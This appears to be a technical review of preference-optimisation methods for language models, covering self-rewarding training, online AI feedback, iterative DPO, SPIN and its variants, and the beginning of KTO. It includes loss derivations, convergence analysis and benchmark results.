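Xu and colleagues had developed a loss of their own, Pairwise Cringe, which did slightly better, with 52.0% on the human pairs and 54.7% after the fresh ones. It trains the model to imitate the preferred response. For each token of the rejected response, it samples an alternative from the model's five likeliest other tokens and pushes the rejected token's score below the alternative's. Merely lowering a token's probability might raise that of rare or poor tokens, so the loss provides a plausible replacement.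 A gate multiplies the whole loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imitate}}(y_w) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cringe}}(y_l)\big], \qquad M = \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x).$$

Here $b$ sets the margin at which the gate begins to close, $\tau$ sets how gradually it closes, and $\alpha$ weights the rejected response. The gate closes once the preferred response is much more likely than the rejected one, similar to how the weight in DPO's gradient shrinks. The method uses no reference model or KL penalty, and the researchers saw no degradation without them.

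That system's reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the policy as its own judge, hoping that the labels would improve along with the responses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The policy answered each prompt four times and scored its answers out of five, with one point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. Because these scores vary between attempts, the researchers averaged three evaluations of each answer.

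On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is supervised fine-tuning, so the figures cover two rounds of DPO. Likewise, Xu and colleagues count offline DPO as their first iteration, so they ran only one round on fresh responses. Yuan and colleagues also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves in a blind test, and the later models' advantage over the SFT baseline grew there as well. The answers became much longer, which may account for part of the gain.

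The policy became a better judge, though mostly before self-rewarding began. A model fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of held-out pairs. Adding the evaluation examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two DPO rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

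In February 2024, Guo and colleagues reduced the round to a single training step. Their method, online AI feedback, samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy and uses a second model to judge which is better. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The judge compared each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first.

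Human raters compared the online models with offline versions trained on existing human preferences:

| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

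SLiC, a third preference loss, is zero for a pair once its margin is wide enough. Online training had a large advantage over offline training with all three losses. On the summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. But the online models were trained on PaLM 2-L's preference labels and the offline ones on people's, so the experiment changed the labeller as well as the source of the responses.

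A prompted judge is easy to redirect, whereas a reward model would normally need retraining. When Guo and colleagues prompted theirs to prefer shorter answers, the trained model's answers fell from an average of about 120 tokens to about 40 and still beat the SFT model's. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that asking a judge only to choose between responses discards useful information. They have it score each response and use the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning. In their tests, AI scores agreed with human judgements more consistently than AI choices did, and the resulting models beat those trained with online AI feedback and those trained with online RLHF.

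### Correct answers as labels

An automatic checker can label responses to mathematics problems with known answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 worked solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems from Llama 2 70B Chat. They drew ten pairs per problem, each with a preferred solution that reached the right final answer and a rejected one that did not. They trained the model on these pairs, then repeated the process on the same problems with the new model.

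They ran the method on two more benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The figures are test accuracy in per cent:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, and a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. ARC accuracy still improved. The gains shrank quickly from round to round, which Pang and colleagues take as a sign of an upper limit, especially since the prompts never changed.

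"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" also tested whether later rounds help only because they add data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while two ordinary rounds gave 78.0%. This is the most direct evidence from these early systems that updating the model before sampling again brings a gain that more samples from the old model do not.

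Their loss has an extra term, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token of the winning solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The NLL term made a large difference. Without it, DPO on the same first-round GSM8K pairs reached only 61.8% accuracy, below the 63.5% from supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. The winning solutions became less likely during plain DPO training but more likely when the NLL term was included. A preferred response can therefore lose probability under DPO even when the policy generated both responses in the pair.

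The term does not always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to an iterative, multi-turn form of DPO and got worse results, which the paper attributes to further collapse of the model's distribution. The paper's strongest model had first gone through three epochs of SFT, but that alone probably doesn't explain the different result, because Pang and colleagues also tried plain DPO after SFT on the winning solutions, and it did no better (60.3%). The models and tasks also differed, so developers should probably test the term in their own setting.

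### A public recipe and its reward model

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published models, data and code for a complete pipeline. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B themselves, trained a reward model on public preference datasets, and ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The results on three chat benchmarks were:

| | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
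| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |

They then repeated the training with labels from UltraRM-13B, a public reward model that was weaker at judging safety and reasoning. The model scored 20.7 on AlpacaEval, lower than offline DPO, and 24.3 on Arena-Hard, slightly higher than offline DPO. On AlpacaEval, changing the reward model made a bigger difference (10.6 points) than moving from offline to iterative training (8.8 points).

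### Samples and pairs

The five systems made quite different choices about how much to sample and how often:

| System | Samples per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Rounds on fresh responses | Size of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 prompts |
| Yuan and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3,964 pairs, then 6,942 |
| Guo and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Every training step | 128 prompts |
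| Pang and colleagues, on GSM8K | 30 | 10 | 4 | 55,000–60,000 pairs |
| Dong and colleagues | 8 or 16 (the paper gives both) | 1 | 3 | 20,000 prompts |

When a checker labels the responses, a prompt yields a preference pair only if its samples include both a right and a wrong answer. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of getting both in $N$ independent samples is $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, that is 19% with four samples and 79% with 30. The chances are the same for a problem it solves 95% of the time, so pairs become scarcer as the policy improves. On ARC, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. For the later rounds they raised the sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, hoping to get enough wrong answers.

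Sampling more responses per prompt soon brings smaller returns. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 82.0% on GSM8K with six samples per prompt, 83.5% with 12 and 83.9% with 30. On MATH, it gained two points when the number of samples rose from six to 12, but did not improve further with 30.

Pairing the best response with the worst gives a wide score gap, which makes it less likely that noise in the reward model has reversed the label. Dong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason: a second policy should explore where the data leave most uncertainty about the main policy, without moving too far from it. Nobody has a formula for that uncertainty in a real language model, so they approximate it by making the two responses as different in reward as possible.

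Picking the best of $N$ samples stays close to the policy that produced them. The KL divergence between the best sample and an ordinary one is at most $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, which is 1.2 for eight samples and 2.4 for 30. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic RLHF run in which responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times as likely as under the initial model. If that corresponds to a KL divergence of about 25, matching it by picking the best sample from the initial model would require some 200 billion samples per prompt. Several rounds can reach the same divergence in smaller steps, because each round samples from the model trained in the previous one.

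The number of samples also affects which labeller is practical. For $N$ responses to a prompt, a reward model that scores each response needs $N$ evaluations, while a judge that compares every pair needs $N(N-1)/2$, or 28 for eight responses. Dong and colleagues trained both kinds. The pairwise model was more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%), but they used the scoring model, partly because it needs less computation and partly because a length penalty is easy to subtract from a score.

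### Rounds and reference models

Long rounds are convenient because a developer can generate all the responses with fast inference software, label them in bulk, and then train as in ordinary DPO. But the responses go stale as the policy changes during the round. The first round of *RLHF Workflow* has about 310 updates (two passes over 20,000 pairs in batches of 128), and the last update uses responses generated before the first. In online AI feedback, each update uses responses the current policy has just generated. Separate experiments are needed to measure how much staleness DPO can tolerate.

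The choice of reference model affects how far the policy can move. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference in every round, as Guo and colleagues did at every step, while Pang and colleagues replaced it each round with the previous round's policy. In the summary example, if the old reference were kept, the same pair would start the next round with an implicit reward gap of 0.8 and a loss of 0.371. Replacing the reference would reset the gap to zero and the loss to 0.693, so DPO would weight the pair as heavily as it did at first, even though the policy had already learned it.

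Suppose the reward $r$ never changes and each round reaches its exact optimum. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimum, and fresh data only improve the estimate of it. With a moving reference, each round multiplies the previous policy by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\pi_T(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.033$. In the earlier two-response case, where 60% of people prefer A, the optimum favours A by 58 to 1 after one round and by about 3,300 to 1 after two. Real training stops well short of these optima, but each update of the reference still weakens the constraint keeping the policy close to the SFT model, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

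A round can start training from one model and use another as the reference. Dong and colleagues started each round from the latest policy but kept the SFT model as the reference. This halved the training time compared with restarting from the SFT model, with no visible loss of performance. They also kept the pairs from earlier rounds, whereas Pang and colleagues used only the newest pairs but suggested that reusing the old ones might help.

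### Compared with PPO

Iterative DPO and the PPO stage of RLHF both sample from the policy and have a labeller judge the results, but they turn those judgements into an update differently. The RLHF objective is an average over responses that the policy generates, so changing the policy's weights changes which responses enter the average. PPO estimates the effect of a weight change on this average from sampled rewards, and the estimate is noisy. To reduce the noise, PPO trains a value network, which predicts the reward that a partly written response will eventually earn. PPO therefore keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value network.

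Once the pairs are labelled, iterative DPO treats them as ordinary training data. The loss is supervised, its gradient is exact for a given pair, and there is no value network. Online DPO works the same way, although the policy's weights affect both the sampling and the loss. Guo and colleagues compute the gradient through the loss but not the sampling. Winata and colleagues write the objective as the ordinary DPO loss on pairs sampled from a copy of the current policy, with no gradient passing through the copy.

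In a four-way comparison of Reddit summaries, human raters preferred online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7% and RLHF's 6%. RLAIF, which is RLHF with AI-labelled preferences, got 3%, and the rest were ties.

In exchange, the developer loses much of DPO's simplicity. The three rounds of *RLHF Workflow* required 480,000 responses at eight per prompt, or 960,000 at 16, to produce at most 60,000 pairs. Pang and colleagues sampled about 225,000 solutions per round on GSM8K. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently beats the offline version but describes it as computationally expensive because it repeats generation and labelling. Unless a checker can decide which answer is right, the developer usually also needs a reward model, which DPO had removed, or a language-model judge to label the responses.

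## January 2024: SPIN, training against the model's own earlier answers

Iterative DPO needs a labeller in every round. In January 2024, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles proposed a method without one, called SPIN. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an ordinary SFT dataset, which already holds one written answer to each prompt, and treat that answer as better than anything the model writes. Each round goes as follows:

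1. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to each prompt in the dataset.
2. The dataset's answer $y$ becomes the preferred response and $y'$ the rejected one.
3. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using $\pi_t$ as the reference model.
4. The trained policy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, and the next round starts from it.

SPIN generates new responses each round but collects no new preferences, because nobody compares the model's answer with the dataset's. One prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The SFT model replied that 55% drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably invented. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about lacking access to current data, then names buses as traditionally the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model's reply also opened with a disclaimer and contained no percentages.

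### From a game to a loss

Chen and colleagues derive the method from a game between two players, much like a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples and a second learns to tell them from real data. In SPIN, the second player is a scoring function $f$ that should give the dataset's answers higher scores than the policy's. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}),$$

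where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that the dataset's answers came from. A linear loss would also fit the game, but the scores could then grow without limit.

The generator's task is to write responses that $f$ scores highly without moving too far from the previous policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big).$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so its solution is $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\exp(f(x,y)/\beta)$.

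A generative adversarial network would train the two players separately. SPIN avoids this by restricting $f$ to functions of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is a language model. With such an $f$, the exponential equals $\pi_\theta/\pi_t$, the two copies of $\pi_t$ cancel, and the best generator is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Training the scorer therefore also produces the next generator. Putting this form of $f$ into the first formula gives the SPIN loss:

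$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\ell\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

Since $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with a reference model that is updated every round. The derivation makes no assumption about how people choose between responses, and it allows other convex, decreasing functions for $\ell$. Unlike later self-play methods, which search for an equilibrium under a preference function, SPIN always trains the opponent to imitate a fixed dataset.

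### Where the updates stop

SPIN has a natural stopping point, unlike iterative DPO with a fixed reward, where moving the reference model each round compounds the same preference without end. Chen and colleagues prove that if $\pi_t$ already equals $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, then $\pi_t$ minimises the loss at every $\beta$. The dataset's answer and the policy's are then two draws from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. Any policy that lowers the loss on one order raises it by at least as much on the reverse.

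They also prove that if $\pi_t$ differs from $p_{\mathrm{data}}$, there is some $\beta$ for which $\pi_t$ does not minimise the loss. The proof depends on the choice of $\beta$ because it compares $\pi_t$ with only one alternative, $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ itself, which is certain to have a lower loss only when $\beta$ is small enough.

For the logistic loss, a further theorem gives the exact result of a round, provided that the model can represent it:

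$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This follows from comparing any two responses $a$ and $b$. The pair in which $a$ is the dataset's answer and $b$ the policy's appears with probability $p_{\mathrm{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $p_{\mathrm{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the log of the ratio between these probabilities. Each response's implicit reward is therefore $\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}}{\pi_t}$ plus a constant, and dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula. The update makes responses that the policy produces too rarely more likely and those it produces too often less likely. As the policy approaches the data distribution, the log ratio shrinks to zero.

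### When exact updates converge

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the dataset's distribution gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio $p_{\mathrm{data}}/\pi_t$ is 3 for A and 0.5 for B.

At $\beta = 1$, the update multiplies each probability by its ratio and reaches the target, (0.6, 0.4). At $\beta = 2$, it multiplies by the square roots of the ratios, which gives about (0.38, 0.62) after normalising, roughly halfway to the target. At $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies by the squares of the ratios, 9 and 0.25, and overshoots to (0.9, 0.1).

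Chen and colleagues infer from their theorem that training naturally converges to $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. Their formula supports this only for some values of $\beta$. Let $g_t$ be the gap between the policy's log-odds and the target's:

$$g_t = \log\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} - \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(A)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(B)}.$$

Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$g_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) g_t.$$

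The gap shrinks only if $1 - 1/\beta$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\beta > 1/2$. This condition follows from the theorem but does not appear in the paper. It applies to every pair of responses, however many responses there are.

| $\beta$ | Gap multiplied by | P(A) after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
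| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | −9 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

When $\beta$ is above 1, the policy approaches the target from one side. When $\beta$ is between 1/2 and 1, the policy overshoots the target by less each round. At exactly 1/2, the probability of A alternates between 0.2 and 0.9 forever, and at lower values the swings grow. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first round gives odds of about 15 million to 1 in favour of A.

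According to the paper's appendix, Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in the first three rounds and 5.0 in the fourth. Exact updates with $\beta = 0.1$ would diverge, yet the model improved in all three rounds, probably because training stopped far short of the exact optimum. The first round had about 1,560 small updates, from two passes over 50,000 pairs in batches of 64. In the two-response case, a policy moving from 0.2 towards an optimum near 1 passes through the target of 0.6, so stopping early can leave it close to the target.

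The formula also assumes unlimited samples from both distributions. In practice, each prompt has one dataset answer and only one or two sampled ones, so a large enough model could keep lowering the loss by making the sampled answers less and less likely, whatever $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is. In partial training, $\beta$ mainly determines how soon a pair stops contributing much to the gradient. Each pair's gradient weight starts at 0.5. Once the log-ratio of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by 1, the weight is 0.475 at $\beta = 0.1$ but 0.007 at $\beta = 5$. Raising $\beta$ in the last round therefore kept the policy close to where it was before that round.

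### The experiment

Chen and colleagues began with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. They sampled 50,000 prompts from those dialogues, using only the first exchange of each, and ran four rounds of training. From the second round on, they combined the new pairs with those from the previous round, for a total of 100,000 pairs per round.

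Their main measure was the average score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The table also has three of the six tests and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
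| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.46 | 6.65 | 6.78 | – |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the rise in the average, while MMLU fell slightly. The average rose by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points in successive rounds. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching a limit. But they had cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ fiftyfold for the final round, and either change would make the gains smaller.

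Generating new responses for the second round seems to have helped. Training longer on the first round's pairs brought only modest gains after the second pass and never matched the second round's score. However, the second round also had twice as many pairs, which may explain part of the difference. The run took about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, including less than six hours to generate the responses.

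One more pass of SFT on the full dataset lowered the average to 57.23. The theory does not explain why SPIN did so much better, because SFT has the same optimum, $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. The two methods also have the same expected gradient direction at the start of a round, when the policy still equals $\pi_t$. The rejected responses are then samples from the policy itself, over which the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero, so only a term proportional to the SFT gradient remains. Any advantage must come from later in the round, or from the particular samples and the optimiser.

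### The comparison with DPO

Hugging Face had also trained the same SFT model with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 ratings. That model averaged 61.31, above SPIN's first round and below its second. Chen and colleagues then ran DPO on the same pairs after the fourth round of SPIN and reached 64.05, with most of the gain on TruthfulQA and Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

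SPIN therefore matched one offline DPO model without any preference labels. This result is weaker evidence about how the two methods compare in general, because SPIN had four rounds of training and DPO had only one. Most of the leaderboard's tests are also multiple-choice, whereas preference data mainly teaches a model to write answers that people or judges like. The gain from adding DPO suggests that the preference pairs contained information that the SFT dataset did not.

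### A ceiling at the data

Every preferred response in this experiment came from OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe the responses as human and present SPIN as a way for a model to improve itself without feedback from stronger models. They also note that the UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs. SPIN therefore taught a 7-billion-parameter model to write more like OpenAI's models, while the DPO model learned from GPT-4's ratings. Both comparisons in the paper are between ways of using OpenAI's models, and neither tests whether SPIN can extract more from human writing.

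Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SPIN's fixed target distribution also puts a ceiling on its performance, and they suggest a changing target as future work. The ceiling can take effect well before the policy matches the data overall, because SPIN trains against the policy's answer to a prompt even when it is better than the dataset's. Self-rewarding models have no fixed winner, because their judge picks one from several new answers, though it may pick badly.

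As the policy improves, more of SPIN's labels become wrong or arbitrary. When the distribution of its answers matches that of the human-written answers, each label is as likely to be wrong as right. The stopping theorem guarantees that these errors cancel over unlimited data, but a model trained on one pair per prompt can still learn from them.

The imitation can also be superficial. Another example in the paper is a question about how economic growth in the town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about having no access to current data and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer opened with a similar disclaimer, but then gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year and attributed it to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. Neither the figure nor the report appears in the dataset's answer.

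### Playing against older versions

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) applies SPIN's loss to image generators, with an image in place of the written response. Other researchers studied how stable SPIN was over several rounds.

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that SPIN's official code differs from the published algorithm. The code takes half of its rejected responses from the latest policy and half from the one before, which matches the mixed dataset in Chen and colleagues' experiment. To measure the effect, they trained gemma-2b, a small Google model, on UltraChat for three rounds. With rejected responses from the two latest policies, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.19 and then 47.60. With responses from the latest policy alone,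 it stayed almost flat, at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. At least for this small model, the improvement depended on a detail missing from the published algorithm.

Both of these runs included another change. Alami and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the base model $\pi_0$, in this case gemma-2b before any of this training, which amounts to using the reference model

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{\alpha}\, \pi_0(y|x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

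The reference moves as in SPIN at $\alpha = 1$ and stays fixed at $\alpha = 0$. Below 0.8 the policy stayed too close to the original model to improve much, so they report only $\alpha = 0.95$. There is less evidence for this penalty because they compare it with plain SPIN only in charts of MT-Bench scores by category. It seems to help most in the humanities and the sciences.

In the exact-update calculation, the penalty does not prevent overshooting. If the rejected responses come from the latest policy, the multiplier on the gap becomes $\alpha - 1/\beta$, so convergence requires $\beta > 1/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.513 at $\alpha = 0.95$, which is slightly stricter than SPIN's own condition. The policies also settle between the original model and $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ instead of reaching $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. Any practical benefit probably comes from limiting drift during partial training.

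### Later attempts to stabilise SPIN

Two later papers from one group at Nanjing University and Alibaba reran SPIN for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples and found that it peaked in the third. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, started from Mistral-7B, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, from the same Zephyr model as Chen and colleagues. Each paper also introduced a replacement, called SPACE and T-SPIN respectively. The scores are averages over ten tests, but the two papers chose different tests, so only rows with the same model are comparable:

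| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN on Mistral | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE on Mistral | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN on Zephyr | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN on Zephyr | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

The Zephyr rerun partly supports the original result. SPIN had gained 10.8 points on GSM8K by the third round, close to the 11.3 that Chen and colleagues found, but it then lost some of that gain. The reruns used only the newest policy's responses in each round, without the mixing that helped in Alami and colleagues' test, which may account for some of the instability.

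The Zephyr experiments also weaken the case against SFT. Chen and colleagues had found that another pass of SFT made the model worse, but here further SFT on the full 200,000 examples raised the average to 42.01, above SPIN in any round. With the same 50,000 examples as SPIN, SFT reached 40.65, against SPIN's best of 41.14. The size of SPIN's advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on the training set-up and the choice of tests.

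Both papers attribute the instability to a vanishing gap. If the policy's response is identical to the dataset's answer, the SPIN loss on that pair is $\log 2$ for every policy, so they conclude that any policy would then be optimal. This conclusion confuses identical responses with identical distributions. When two different responses come from the same distribution, the loss still penalises any policy that departs from $\pi_t$, as the stopping theorem implies. Noisy labels on a finite dataset are a more plausible cause of drift.

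SPACE's loss classifies each response separately as real or generated. With one generated response per prompt, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right) + \log \sigma\!\left(-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

SPACE's exact optimum is $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ after a single round, as SPIN's is at $\beta = 1$. They differ in practice because SPIN, like DPO, can widen the gap between the dataset's answer and the generated one while both become less likely. During SPIN's first round on Mistral, the implicit reward of the dataset's answers fell, and the gap grew only because the reward of the generated answers fell faster. Under SPACE, the reward of the dataset's answers rose. Replacing SPIN's logistic loss with the IPO loss brought no such improvement, with scores between 48.13 and 48.54 over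 the five rounds.

T-SPIN removes the reference model and adds a third response, $y_0$, from the original policy. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{T\text{-}SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}\right) + \gamma\,\ell\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0|x)}\right)\right],$$

with $\beta = 1$ and, after the first round, $\gamma = 0.1$. The second term teaches the policy to prefer its recent responses to its original ones, which gives it something to learn even when the recent responses are hard to tell from the data. Without this term, the average after five rounds was 41.79, compared with 43.47 for the full method and 40.62 for SPIN.

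T-SPIN drops the reference model because SPIN's implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how likely the policy is to write it. In the second round of SPIN on Zephyr, nearly half of the examples combined a higher reward with a lower log-likelihood. But without a reference model, T-SPIN loses SPIN's stopping point, so a policy that reached $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ would not be guaranteed to stay there. The first term of its loss would then be lowest for a policy that gave every response the same probability, and the second term would not generally restore the match to the data. The steady scores over five rounds therefore come from partial training.

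## February 2024: KTO, learning from single good or bad labels

DPO, IPO and SPIN all need two responses to the same prompt. Much user feedback doesn't come in pairs, because someone who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer has usually seen only that answer. In February 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford University and Contextual AI proposed KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The responses stay fixed during training, as in ordinary DPO. Ethayarajh presented the method in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO* as an easier and cheaper way for companies to align models on their own data.

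### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes such as gambles. People compare an outcome with a reference point, such as their current wealth, and see it as a gain or a loss. They are loss-averse, so losing $100 affects them more than winning $100. They also show diminishing sensitivity, so each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before.

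In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the value that a person attaches to a gain or loss of size $s$, measured from the reference point:

$$v_{\text{gain}}(s) = s^{\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}}(s) = -\lambda\, s^{\alpha}.$$

In their experiments, the median values were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. A $100 gain then has a value of 57.5, and a $100 loss has a value of −129.5. Doubling the gain raises its value by only 84%.

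KTO replaces the dollars with the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. One likely cause is that the power function has an infinite slope at the reference point, where every example starts when the policy equals the reference model. The logistic function keeps the S shape, steep in the middle and flatter on both sides, but its slope is finite everywhere. Unlike the power function, it also has an upper and a lower limit.

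Prospect theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities. KTO leaves this part out because a person reading a model's answer never sees how likely the other answers were.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of "human-aware losses", or HALOs, that share this structure. Let $r(x,y)$ be the log-ratio, possibly multiplied by a positive factor. A loss belongs to the family if, apart from a constant, it is the average over the data of

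$$a\; v\Big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big),$$

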